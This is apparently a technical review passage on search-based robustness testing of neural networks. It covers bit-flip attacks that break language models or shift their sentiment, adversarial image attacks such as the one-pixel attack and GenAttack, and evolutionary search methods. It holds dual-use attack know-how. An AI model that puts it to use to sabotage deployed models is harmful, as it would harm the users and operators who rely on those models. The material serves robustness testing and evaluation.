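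### Critical bits in language models

Guo and colleagues looked for the second kind of fault in seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They considered only changes that kept the weight within the normal range for its layer, which a simple check for extreme values would miss. They used gradients to rank the possible changes, then tested the highest-ranked ones.

With weights in a 16-bit format, changing one bit was enough to reduce every model's accuracy to zero on both main benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the undamaged models had scored 53% to 77%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the damaged models were probably no longer producing usable answers. With compressed 8-bit weights, and changes limited to those weights, one bit was enough in 11 of 14 cases, and the other three took three to seven bits.

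These are the best results from three runs, measured on only 100 questions each, but the effect is too large to be luck. A model with chance accuracy of 25% would get all 100 questions wrong about three times in ten trillion.

For reliability, the probability of such a fault matters as much as the damage. In the 16-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Guo and colleagues found 52 bits that could each push MMLU accuracy below chance if flipped. The model has about 128 billion bits, so a random fault has about a 1 in 2.5 billion chance of hitting one of those 52. The true risk from random faults is higher, because the search tested relatively few bits and excluded changes that produce extreme values, but the results don't show that a random fault is likely to disable the model.

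Bayesian fault injection is a way to study this second question. The tester assigns each possible fault a probability, based for instance on known hardware error rates, and uses statistical inference to estimate how often the network will fail and which faults are responsible. Bayesian optimisation, by contrast, searches for the highest-scoring strategy, however unlikely it is to occur by accident. A bit flip that is rare but very damaging would therefore score highly in Bayesian optimisation, but could contribute almost nothing to the estimated failure rate.

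*SilentStriker* (2025) describes GenBFA, an evolutionary search for critical weights. It first scores how sensitive the model is to each weight, then uses genetic operations to refine which weights it selects. According to Guo and colleagues, GenBFA caused large drops in accuracy in 8-bit models by changing 3 to 10 bits. *SilentStriker* adds that the damaged models produced gibberish, which users would notice immediately.

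*Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) has a subtler aim, to shift the sentiment of a model's answers. It combines the two approaches, using gradients to shortlist bits and then a genetic algorithm to search for the best set among them, because a greedy search may miss bits that work only in combination. Such combinations matter less when the goal is a complete breakdown, since Guo and colleagues usually needed to flip only one bit.

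All these searches rely heavily on gradients. An 8-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format has about 8 × 10²¹ pairs of bits, so no evolutionary search could cover even the pairs without first discarding most of them. The success of these searches is better evidence for combining evolutionary search with gradients than for evolutionary search alone.

### Searching for better weights, and for worse ones

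A fairer test of a search method gives it no gradients and compares it with random sampling. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, though they were looking for weight changes that improve a language model. They started from RandOpt, which adds random noise to all the weights of a trained model, scores each altered copy on a set of questions and keeps the best copies. RandOpt can work because many weight settings close to those of a large trained model perform slightly better.

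The alternative was Bayesian optimisation, a form of sequential model-based optimisation, which uses earlier scores to decide which copy to try next. It can't search over billions of weights, so Cendra and colleagues drew 64 random directions in weight space and searched only over how to mix them and how far to move. They also ran random search within the same 64 directions, to see how much of any improvement came from using earlier scores and how much from the smaller space. They describe evolution strategies, which combine the scores of many random changes into one step, but did not test them.

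Two of their seven settings show how much the outcome of the comparison can vary. The first uses a 0.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, and the second uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems. The selection score is accuracy on the questions that guided the search, and the test score is accuracy on new ones.

| Method | Evaluations | Countdown: selection / test (%) | MATH500: selection / test (%) |
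|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | – | 4.47 / 0.35 | 58.00 / 41.00 |
| Random search, 64 directions | 200 | 9.16 / 4.34 | 61.80 / 42.23 |
| RandOpt | 200 | 9.22 / 5.58 | 61.80 / 41.80 |
| RandOpt | 1,000 | 13.16 / 6.81 | 63.30 / 39.80 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 200 | 17.12 / 9.34 | 63.75 / 40.43 |

On Countdown, Bayesian optimisation beat RandOpt with a fifth of the evaluations. On MATH500, it reached the highest selection score but did slightly worse than the unaltered model on new questions. It beat random search over the same directions on the selection score in all seven settings, but on the test score in only five.

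Cendra and colleagues attributed the difference to candidates that scored well on the selection questions by luck. In one run on school-level mathematics problems, they tested all 200 candidates on new questions. Accuracy on the new questions rose with the selection score until the selection score reached about 80%. Above that, selection scores rose as high as 88%, but accuracy on new questions stayed at about 68%. A search that is better at maximising a noisy score is also better at finding lucky candidates. Increasing the number of selection questions from 200 to 1,000 improved both the best and the worst runs.

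A tester can search for harmful weight changes by reversing the sign of the score. Luck again affects which change scores highest, so the change that looks most damaging on 200 questions will usually look less damaging on new ones. The tester should therefore measure the final result on questions that the search never used. Without this check, small differences between the "worst cases" found by two search methods mean little.

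Bayesian optimisation's advantage over random sampling may not carry over to the search for harmful changes. It gained most on the small Countdown model, where good changes were rare, and little or nothing where no method could improve the model much. Harmful changes are probably much more common than helpful ones, at least when the noise is large, so random search could find serious damage quickly and leave less room for improvement. A strict limit on the size of the change would make harmful changes rarer and could restore the advantage.

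The choice of 64 directions matters even more. Each random direction changes practically every weight in the model, and no mixture of 64 of them will change only one of its several billion weights. A search in this space could therefore never find the single-weight faults that Guo and colleagues discovered, however many evaluations it used.

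## What the search maximises

The objective function affects which perturbations a search finds, even when the network, search space and budget stay the same. For example, a search that maximises the loss of accuracy and one that maximises the number of active neurons can find different worst-case perturbations of the same images.

### Scoring one image

Suppose a classifier with three classes receives a picture of a cat. Here are its output probabilities for the original picture and for three perturbed copies, with invented numbers:

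| Perturbation | Cat | Dog | Truck | Misclassified (1 = yes) | Loss | Margin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.22 | −0.65 |
| Blur | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.69 | −0.05 |
| Noise | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.15 |
| Blur and noise | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.15 |

The simplest objective is 1 for a misclassified picture and 0 for a correct one. This creates a plateau. A blur that almost changes the label scores 0, the same as one that has little effect, so the score can't guide the search towards a misclassification.

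The loss does have a slope. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so here it depends only on the probability of "cat". Noise lowers that probability more than blur does and therefore gets a higher loss. But blur brings the picture much closer to a wrong label, because all the probability that "cat" loses goes to "dog", while noise splits it between two rivals.

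The margin score is the highest probability among the incorrect classes minus the correct class's probability. It ranks blur above noise, and it is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes this probability-based version. An older version, from Carlini and Wagner, uses logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities.

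Logits are useful when a network is very confident. Suppose there are two classes and a perturbation cuts the correct class's lead in logits from 40 to 20. In single-precision arithmetic, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 in both cases, so the loss stays at 0 and doesn't reflect the progress. The logit margin score does, rising from −40 to −20.

Gradient attacks have a similar problem. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) explains that multiplying all the logits by a constant can make the cross-entropy gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The paper's alternative loss divides the logit margin by another gap between logits, so the constant cancels out.

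A poorly chosen objective can make a network look much more robust than it is. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses a defence against which the same gradient attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy as its objective and over 32% of the time with the logit margin. Switching between these two objectives normally changes the success rate by a few percentage points at most.

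### Scoring a whole test set

A strategy such as "blur at level 2" applies to many images at once, and the search usually maximises the resulting drop in accuracy. Accuracy is the fraction of test images classified correctly, so it changes in large steps when there are few images.

Suppose a network classifies five images correctly, each with a margin score of −0.60. One strategy raises all five scores to −0.02, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Another raises one image's score to 0.10 and leaves the others unchanged, so accuracy drops by 20 percentage points. The second strategy does more damage, but the first may be better to build on, since a slightly stronger version could make the network misclassify all five images. The first also has the higher average margin score, at −0.02 against −0.46. A tester can search with the average margin and still report the drop in accuracy. With thousands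 of images, accuracy changes in small enough steps to guide the search.

### Zhang and colleagues' confidence score

For their combined search over inputs, labels and parameters, Zhang and colleagues proposed a score that resembles an average margin. They call it the cumulative confidence decision boundary, or C-CDD:

C-CDD = average over all inputs x of f(x)[i] − f(x)[j].

Here i is the desired class and j is the class with the highest predicted probability. When the prediction is correct, i and j are the same class, and the difference is zero. Compare two outputs for which the first class is correct:

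| Output | C-CDD term | Lead over strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 | 0.82 |
| (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 | 0.05 |

Only wrong predictions contribute to the score, and always negatively, so a perturbation could shrink every lead in the test set from 0.82 to 0.05 without changing it. Zhang and colleagues interpret a lower score as greater uncertainty, but the output (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) contributes −0.97 even though the network is nearly certain of a wrong answer. The score measures how many predictions are wrong and how confident the network is in them. It would measure a margin if j were the most probable class other than the desired one.

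The article also uses the score in two conflicting ways. Its stated goal is the largest absolute change in C-CDD, but its evolutionary algorithm keeps whichever of the old and new strategies has the lower C-CDD. Suppose the unperturbed network scores −0.20. Strategy A brings the score to −0.02, a change of 0.18, and strategy B brings it to −0.30, a change of 0.10. The evolutionary algorithm would keep B, but the stated goal favours A, even though A improved the predictions, as brightening dark photographs might.

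The two rules agree if the unperturbed network makes no errors, because the score can then only fall. Otherwise, the article's model-based search, which uses the absolute change, could return a strategy that raises the score, while its evolutionary search returns one that lowers it. Absolute change is a reasonable goal for studying instability in general, but a tester looking for damage should search for lower scores.

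### The case for neuron coverage

Some objectives measure activity inside the network instead of its output. A network is made of neurons, units that each combine several numbers into one and pass the result on. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) defined neuron coverage as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input.

Neuron coverage is based on code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. Code that no test runs may contain a bug, and Pei and colleagues reasoned that a neuron no test activates may be part of a faulty rule. Code coverage doesn't help with networks, because ten random inputs ran 100% of the code for each of their 15 networks but activated at most about a third of the neurons.

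Suppose a network has eight neurons and a photograph activates the first five, so coverage, the share of neurons activated so far, is 62.5%. A blurred copy activates only neurons 1 to 4 and is misclassified, but coverage doesn't change. A brightened copy activates neurons 6 and 7 and is classified correctly, and coverage rises to 87.5%. A search that maximises coverage would keep the brightened copy and gain nothing from the blurred one, even though only the blurred one exposed an error. An input's score also depends on what the search has already tried, since a second brightened copy that activated the same neurons would add nothing.

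*DeepXplore* therefore combined coverage with disagreement between several networks trained for the same task. It used gradients to alter an image until one network disagreed with the others. A weighted term in the objective also rewarded activating a previously inactive neuron.

Pei and colleagues tested the extra term in three experiments, each with 2,000 handwritten digits. Coverage rose by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, and the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. They considered this worthwhile because the inputs became more diverse. However, they measured diversity as the average distance between an altered image and its own original, so a hundred nearly identical images would score well if they were all far from the original. The result shows that the changes got larger, but it is weak evidence that the failures became more varied.

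In *DeepEvolution*, Ben Braiek and Khomh maximised only neuron coverage. Their fitness function was 0.1 times the number of neurons that the altered image activated but its original did not, plus the number that no earlier image had activated. Starting from 50 images of digits, their seven metaheuristics raised coverage from 44.77% to between 86.57% and 94.85%, and each found hundreds of misclassified images.

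Ben Braiek and Khomh took this as support for maximising coverage, but in their results coverage seems only loosely connected to the number of misclassified images found. The bat algorithm reached the highest coverage, 94.85%, and found 488 misclassified images, while the whale optimisation algorithm found 1,702 at 94.55% coverage. They also didn't run the same algorithms with a different objective, so many of the failures may have come from trying many strong transformations.

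### The evidence against it

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued early on that the failures credited to high coverage more likely came from searches already looking for adversarial inputs.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of coverage more directly by adding a term that promotes it to two standard gradient attacks. They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the attack's success in only 2 of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make images look less natural, with coverage and naturalness negatively correlated in 44 of 64 results. The researchers warn against making coverage the objective, though they don't call it useless.

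*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that improving coverage did not help improve robustness. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a comparison in which DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, was less effective than projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps while limiting the size of the perturbation.

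*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, found mostly weak links between coverage and errors, robustness or fairness. In one study, though, errors correlated with surprise coverage, which is based on how unusual the neurons' activity is compared with the training data. Ordinary neuron coverage rose with the number of classes in a test set, especially when there were few classes, so it may reveal a test set that lacks variety even though it is a poor guide to failures.

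More elaborate measures have brought new problems. Neural coverage (NLC) avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the neurons' outputs vary. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail with a single neuron. Two inputs with outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so coverage falls even though the tester has tried more inputs. NLC's inventors suggested ignoring inputs that lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the inputs. If 5 and −5 come first, all four inputs stay and the final score is 62.5, while the reverse order gives 100. On real networks, Kim and colleagues found that shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10.42%.

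Kim and colleagues also partly defend coverage. A test set made up entirely of rare, difficult cases can reveal many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves ordinary behaviour untested. A weak correlation between coverage and failures is therefore a good reason not to maximise coverage when the aim is to find failures, but it does not prove that coverage fails to measure thoroughness.

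### Diversity of failures

A search that finds 1,000 failures may have found the same weakness 1,000 times. To check for this, testers can count how many different original images led to a failure, or how many classes the failures involve. Guo, Tao and colleagues describe a finer measure based on entropy:

diversity = −(1/|C|) Σ p_c log p_c,

where |C| is the number of classes and p_c is the share of the failures that belong to class c.

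In a ten-class problem, 100 misclassified cats have a diversity of 0, because every failure belongs to one class. Two misclassified cats and two misclassified dogs have a diversity of 0.07, using natural logarithms. Maximising diversity alone would therefore favour four failures over a hundred, so a search needs another goal too. Classes are also only a rough guide to why a network fails. Blur and noise might make it fail on cats for different reasons, but failures on cats alone would still have a diversity of 0.

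### Damage and fidelity

A search that maximises only the network's error can succeed trivially by destroying the input. If a tester raises the brightness until every photograph is plain white, accuracy falls to the level of guessing. A person couldn't label the photographs either, so the tester learns nothing about the network.

The search therefore also has to take account of fidelity, how closely the perturbed input resembles the original. Here are four invented strategies, with damage and fidelity both on a scale from 0 to 1:

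| Strategy | Damage | Fidelity | Average of the two | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.550 | 0.20 |
| Noise and blur | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 0.40 |
| Heavy blur | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.550 | 0.30 |
| Dimming | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.30 |

With a size limit, the tester maximises damage among the strategies that are faithful enough. The best strategy is noise and blur if fidelity must be at least 0.5, but light noise if the minimum is 0.6. Projected gradient descent limits a norm of the pixel changes. Ben Braiek and Khomh instead rejected images that scored below a threshold on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images' brightness, contrast and structure.

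Limits can also have several parts. In *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) allow any valid change if it affects only a small share of the pixels. Otherwise, they cap the largest change to any pixel. A limit is easy to explain, but the tester has to choose it before knowing what it will exclude.

A weighted sum combines the two goals into one number, w × damage + (1 − w) × fidelity. Carlini and Wagner's attack similarly minimises the size of the change plus a weighted loss. With equal weights, light noise and heavy blur tie for the highest score. Heavy blur scores highest when damage has more weight, and light noise does when it has less. The combination of noise and blur never scores highest, whatever the weight, because on a graph of damage against fidelity it lies below the straight line between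 the other two.

The Pareto front keeps all three strategies. It excludes dimming because combining noise and blur does more damage with higher fidelity. The tester can then decide which of the remaining trade-offs matters, but the search has to find several good strategies instead of one.

### TESTNAV

In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) tested whether searching for the Pareto front is worthwhile. Their tool uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a varied set of trade-offs. They measure damage as the drop in performance, and set it to zero if performance improves.

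The experiments used four benchmarks, each with four perturbations at six levels, including "off". Tiny-ImageNet has 10,000 photographs, altered with speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation. QQP has 1,000 pairs of questions, and the model must decide whether the questions in each pair mean the same thing. HumanEval and MBPP contain 164 and 974 programming tasks. Each benchmark had two fidelity measures. The image measures were SSIM and KID, which compares the features of whole sets of images. The text and code measures were chrF, which compares short runs of characters, and BERT-F1, which compares a language model's internal representations.

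Arif and colleagues evaluated all 1,296 strategies on every benchmark, so they knew the true Pareto fronts, which contained 12 to 30 strategies each. They then measured how quickly four methods found them. The recall score is the share of the front found so far, averaged over the whole search. A random order scores about 0.5. Greedy search moves to the best neighbouring strategy and restarts when it gets stuck. Both greedy search and the ordinary genetic algorithm maximised the smaller of damage and fidelity. These are the averages over ten random seeds, with the best score in each row in bold:

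| Benchmark and fidelity measure | TESTNAV | Greedy | Genetic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, SSIM | **0.704** | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, KID | **0.686** | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| QQP, chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | **0.693** | 0.526 |
| QQP, BERT-F1 | 0.651 | **0.782** | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | **0.753** | 0.502 |
| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 0.730 | **0.783** | 0.767 | 0.522 |
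| MBPP, chrF | **0.697** | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 0.690 | **0.751** | 0.631 | 0.490 |

TESTNAV won three of the eight comparisons, greedy search three and the genetic algorithm two. TESTNAV was the most consistent, never scoring below 0.646, while greedy search did worse than random on one measure. Arif and colleagues conclude that a Pareto search helps when the front is broad. If breadth is measured by the number of strategies on the front, the results support this only partly, because greedy search won on the largest front, which had 30 strategies (MBPP with BERT-F1).

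The comparison also somewhat favours TESTNAV. Arif and colleagues chose its settings from 64 combinations, picking those that best recovered the true fronts on these same benchmarks, and then used the same settings for the genetic algorithm. A tester couldn't tune TESTNAV this way on a new network, because the true front would be unknown.

TESTNAV still had to evaluate 35.8% to 89.3% of all the strategies, or about 464 to 1,157, to find the complete front. Testing in random order would take about 1,250 evaluations on average to find all 27 strategies on either Tiny-ImageNet front. At the upper end of its range, TESTNAV therefore needs only slightly fewer evaluations than testing every strategy, though a tester who is content with most of the front can stop earlier.

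When the search used the same evolutionary operators but maximised only damage, with no fidelity objective, its recall score fell to between 0.185 and 0.384, well below random search. One likely reason is that many severe strategies do about the same damage, and only the most faithful of them belongs on the front. On HumanEval, the unperturbed model solved only 38 of the 164 tasks, so the damage can take at most 39 different values across 1,296 strategies.

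Maximising fidelity alone did far better, with scores of 0.612 to 0.771, the highest of which exceeds TESTNAV's best score of 0.730. These results support using fidelity much more strongly than using damage, though Arif and colleagues say that both objectives are necessary. The recall score counts every strategy on the front equally, including those that do little harm, and a search for fidelity finds those first. A tester who cares mainly about serious failures would need a score that gives such failures more weight.

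The choice of fidelity measure also affects how many perturbations the strategies on the front use. On Tiny-ImageNet, the SSIM and KID fronts each contain 27 strategies, but 21 on the SSIM front use only one or two perturbations, compared with 11 on the KID front. Neither measure shows whether a person would still give the image its original label.

Arif and colleagues also tried seven other measures on Tiny-ImageNet, each as the only objective, including four kinds of neuron coverage. The best was k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC), which divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. By the end, the search using KMNC had found 90.0% of the SSIM front, compared with 99.3% for TESTNAV. On the KID front, both found 99.3%.

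This is weaker support for KMNC than it seems. Random search, which visits every strategy once, would have found 100% of both fronts, because the budget allowed 6,480 proposals, five times the number of strategies. The share found by the end mainly shows whether a search kept trying new strategies, and KMNC rewards novelty. A search guided by KMNC would have to find the front early to show that coverage is a good guide.

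## Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a group of strategies, scores them, and builds new strategies from those that scored well. It needs only the scores, so it can maximise any of the objective functions described so far, including those without a usable gradient.

### Selection, crossover and mutation

The group of strategies is called the population, and each round of the search produces a new generation. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most of these algorithms share. Selection picks parents from the population, favouring those with high scores. Variation turns the parents into new strategies, called offspring or children. A second selection step decides which parents and children survive into the next generation.

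Variation usually means crossover, which mixes the entries of two or more parents, or mutation, which changes entries at random. In the earlier example with blur, noise and brightness, a strategy (b, n, l) lists the three levels, which may add up to at most 5, and the drop in accuracy is J = 2b + 3n + l + bn − nl. The parents (2, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 1) score 9 and 7. A child that takes its noise level from (0, 3, 1) and the rest from (2, 1, 0) is (2, 3, 0), the best possible strategy, which scores 19. The opposite mixture is (0, 1, 1), which scores 3. Crossover produces both kinds of child, and selection removes the low-scoring ones. Mutation supplies values that no parent has. If every strategy in the population had noise at level 1, crossover alone could never reach level 3.

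Many algorithms also copy the best strategy unchanged into the next generation. This is elitism, and it ensures that the best score never falls.

### Differential evolution on the blur example

Differential evolution takes its mutations from the differences between members of the population. For each parent, the algorithm draws three other strategies r₁, r₂ and r₃ at random and computes a mutant:

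v = r₁ + F(r₂ − r₃).

The scaling factor F sets the length of the step. Suppose F is 1 and the parent is (0, 5, 0), which scores 15 and is the best strategy with a single factor. If the three draws are (1, 2, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1), then

v = (1, 2, 0) + 1 × [(2, 2, 1) − (1, 1, 1)] = (2, 3, 0).

Crossover then builds the child by taking each entry from either the mutant or the parent. Here, every entry comes from the mutant. The child scores 19, higher than the parent's 15, so it replaces the parent.

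These draws are lucky, but they show why the method can work. The three strategies score only 10, 13 and 6, all below the parent, yet they combine into the best strategy. Adjusting one level at a time from (0, 5, 0) failed because the search had to exchange noise for blur, which differential evolution can do in a single step.

The crossover rate is the probability that an entry comes from the mutant. Partial mixtures are useless in this case because (2, 5, 0) breaks the limit on the total and (0, 3, 0) scores 9. The child reaches 19 only if blur and noise both come from the mutant, which happens 81% of the time at a rate of 0.9 and 25% at 0.5. A high rate therefore works better when factors interact.

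Papers differ on what the crossover rate means. *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2024) uses the mutant's entry when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the rate. Zhang and colleagues, in their version for perturbation strategies, keep the parent's entry when the number falls below the rate. They give 0.9 as an example rate, which would leave a 1% chance of taking both entries from the mutant.

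When levels must be whole numbers, rounding can erase a small step. With F at 0.8, the mutant would be (1.8, 2.8, 0), which rounds to (2, 3, 0). With F at 0.4, it would be (1.4, 2.4, 0), which rounds back to the starting point, (1, 2, 0).

A mutant can also break the limits. If r₁ had been (0, 4, 1), the mutant would have been (1, 5, 1), with a total of 7. The tester can discard such a mutant, give it a very low score, or repair it by lowering levels until the total is 5. There are four ways to take two levels off (1, 5, 1):

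| Repaired strategy | Drop J |
|---|---|
| (1, 4, 0) | 18 |
| (0, 5, 0) | 15 |
| (1, 3, 1) | 12 |
| (0, 4, 1) | 9 |

The repair rule can thus matter as much as the scaling factor, and a paper that leaves it out is hard to reproduce.

As the strategies in a population become more alike, the search takes finer steps because the differences between strategies set the step size. This helps near a good strategy, but elsewhere it can leave the search stuck, because once all the strategies are identical, every difference is zero and no new strategy can appear. Differential evolution delays this convergence by letting each child compete only with its own parent, so a single strong strategy can't quickly fill the population with copies.

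### Evolution strategies and CMA-ES

Evolution strategies rely mainly on mutation. In a very simple version, a single parent produces several random variants, and the best variant becomes the next parent.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) replaces the parent with a probability distribution. It draws each new strategy from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C. The mean is the centre of the search, σ is the overall step size, and the matrix C describes how much each entry varies and which entries tend to vary together. After scoring the samples, the usual rule moves the mean to a weighted average of the best μ of them:

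m_new = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_μx_μ.

Here x₁ is the best sample, and the weights add up to 1, with better samples getting larger weights. Suppose blur and noise can take fractional levels, brightness stays at 0, and the mean is (1, 3), which scores 14. The two best samples are (1.5, 3.5) and (0.8, 3.8), which score 18.75 and 16.04. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the new mean is (1.29, 3.59), which scores about 18.

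The algorithm then adapts C to make steps like the recent successful ones more likely. In this example, once the total reaches 5, more blur requires less noise. A negative covariance between the two would make steps that increase one and reduce the other more common.

*EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) searches over every colour value of a 224 × 224 image, which makes 150,528 variables. A full covariance matrix would have about 11.3 billion distinct entries and take up 45 gigabytes in single precision. Tajima and Ono keep only the 150,528 entries on its diagonal. This makes the search feasible, but the search can no longer learn that two pixels should change together.

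### NSGA-II

NSGA-II, the algorithm behind TESTNAV, handles several objectives by changing how it selects the strategies that survive. It pools the parents with the children and sorts the pool by dominance. One strategy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The strategies that no other strategy dominates form the first front. The algorithm then sets those aside and repeats the test to find the second front, and so on.

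The next generation fills up one front at a time. When a front has more strategies than there are places left, NSGA-II prefers those with the largest crowding distance, a measure of how isolated a strategy is. Here are the four invented strategies from the discussion of fidelity, with light blur added:

| Strategy | Damage | Fidelity | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1 | Infinite |
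| Light blur | 0.25 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Noise and blur | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.83 |
| Heavy blur | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1 | Infinite |
| Dimming | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2 | – |

For each objective, the algorithm divides the gap between a strategy's two neighbours on the front by the front's range. It adds up the results across objectives to get the strategy's distance. For noise and blur, the distance is (0.80 − 0.25)/0.60 + (0.85 − 0.30)/0.60 = 1.83. The strategies at the ends of the front get an infinite distance, so they come first. If there is room for only three strategies, light blur drops out, because light noise offers almost the same trade-off.

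### The one-pixel attack and GenAttack

The best-known use of differential evolution on neural networks changes a single pixel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, described each perturbation with five numbers: two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. They used a population of 400 for up to 100 generations, with F at 0.5 and no crossover. (The paper prints the mutation formula with a plus sign between r₂ and r₃, presumably by mistake, since adding them would soon push the values off the edge of the image.)

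Their headline results come from a CIFAR-10 test set published by the competition site Kaggle, in which many images have unknown alterations such as blur and rotation. They ran a separate search for each of the nine wrong labels and counted an image as vulnerable if any of them succeeded. They later repeated the attack on the original CIFAR-10 images. These are the shares of images for which one pixel was enough:

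| Network | Differential evolution, Kaggle (%) | Random search, Kaggle (%) | Differential evolution, original images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.71 | 49.70 | 22.60 |
| Network in Network | 72.85 | 41.72 | 35.20 |
| VGG16 | 63.53 | 15.57 | 31.40 |

The figures for the original images are a better guide to how vulnerable the networks were, because they cover only images that the networks classified correctly before the attack. The Kaggle figures include some images that the networks had already misclassified. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) uses the same search settings and also excludes images that were already misclassified.

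It is harder to judge how much the evolutionary search contributed, because Su and colleagues report the budget for random search inconsistently. They write that it made 100 attempts per image, but also that both methods had 80,000 evaluations. If random search had only 100 attempts, its success on almost half of the images for one network is remarkable, and differential evolution's lead may come mostly from a larger budget. The lead on VGG16 is strong evidence for the guided search if the budgets were equal.

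The attack's perturbation is also small only in the number of pixels changed. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, the chosen pixel changed by an average of 123 to 145 per colour channel, on a scale of 0 to 255. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) added a control on distortion to the fitness function and changed five pixels instead, by an average of only 19.39 per channel.

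A genetic algorithm can also spread the change over the whole image. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, did this with a population of just six. Their target was a wrong label chosen in advance, and the fitness was

log(probability of the target label) − log(total probability of the other labels).

Each generation keeps the best image and fills the other five places with children. To make each child, the algorithm picks two parents, favouring fitter ones, and takes every pixel value from one parent or the other. It then adds random noise to some of the values and cuts back any change beyond the L-infinity limit.

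When both parents have negative fitness, the printed crossover rule is more likely to take each value from the worse one. It takes each value from parent 1 with probability fitness₁/(fitness₁ + fitness₂), and fitness is negative until the target label has more than half of the probability. With scores of −2 and −6, the better parent would supply only 25% of the values. The attack still worked, perhaps because selection and elitism produced most of the improvement, or because the program differs from the printed rule.

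Alzantot and colleagues compared their attack with ZOO, which estimates gradients by nudging individual pixel values. The query counts are medians over successful attacks:

| Network's task | GenAttack: success / queries | ZOO: success / queries |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% / 996 | 98% / 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% / 804 | 93.3% / 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet photographs | 100% / 11,081 | 18% / 2,611,456 |

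GenAttack's more than 2,000-fold reduction in queries relative to ZOO overstates the advantage of evolution over gradient estimation, because ZOO is an inefficient baseline. Two newer attacks that estimate gradients with fewer queries needed medians of 13,099 and 14,737 on the same ImageNet network, and GenAttack needed only 15% to 25% fewer than these.

Alzantot and colleagues cut the number of queries their genetic algorithm needed on ImageNet from 97,493 to 11,081 with two changes. They evolved a coarser noise pattern and then enlarged it to the size of the image, and they lowered the mutation settings whenever progress stalled.

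### EvoBA against random search

Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu (2021) tested a very simple evolution strategy in *EvoBA*. Their algorithm starts from the original image and picks one pixel at random. It makes several children, each with a different random colour at that pixel, and the child with the lowest probability for the correct label becomes the next parent. The algorithm then repeats this with another pixel. It uses no crossover, and because it has no elitism, the best child replaces its parent even if the child is worse.

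On CIFAR-10, with 30 children per generation and at most 2,000 queries per image, EvoBA succeeded on all 2,000 test images. It needed 179 queries on average and changed 17.67 colour values, or about six pixels. SimBA, an attack that tries fixed changes to one random pixel value after another, also succeeded every time in the team's run of 50 images. It used 207 queries and changed about 99 values.

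Ilie and colleagues compared EvoBA with a purely random attack, which repeatedly changes many pixels of the original image at once. The random attack fooled the network on 69.5% of the images and did better than EvoBA for any budget below 112 queries. With larger budgets it soon levelled off, while EvoBA's guided search went on to reach 100%, including the less fragile images that random search had missed.

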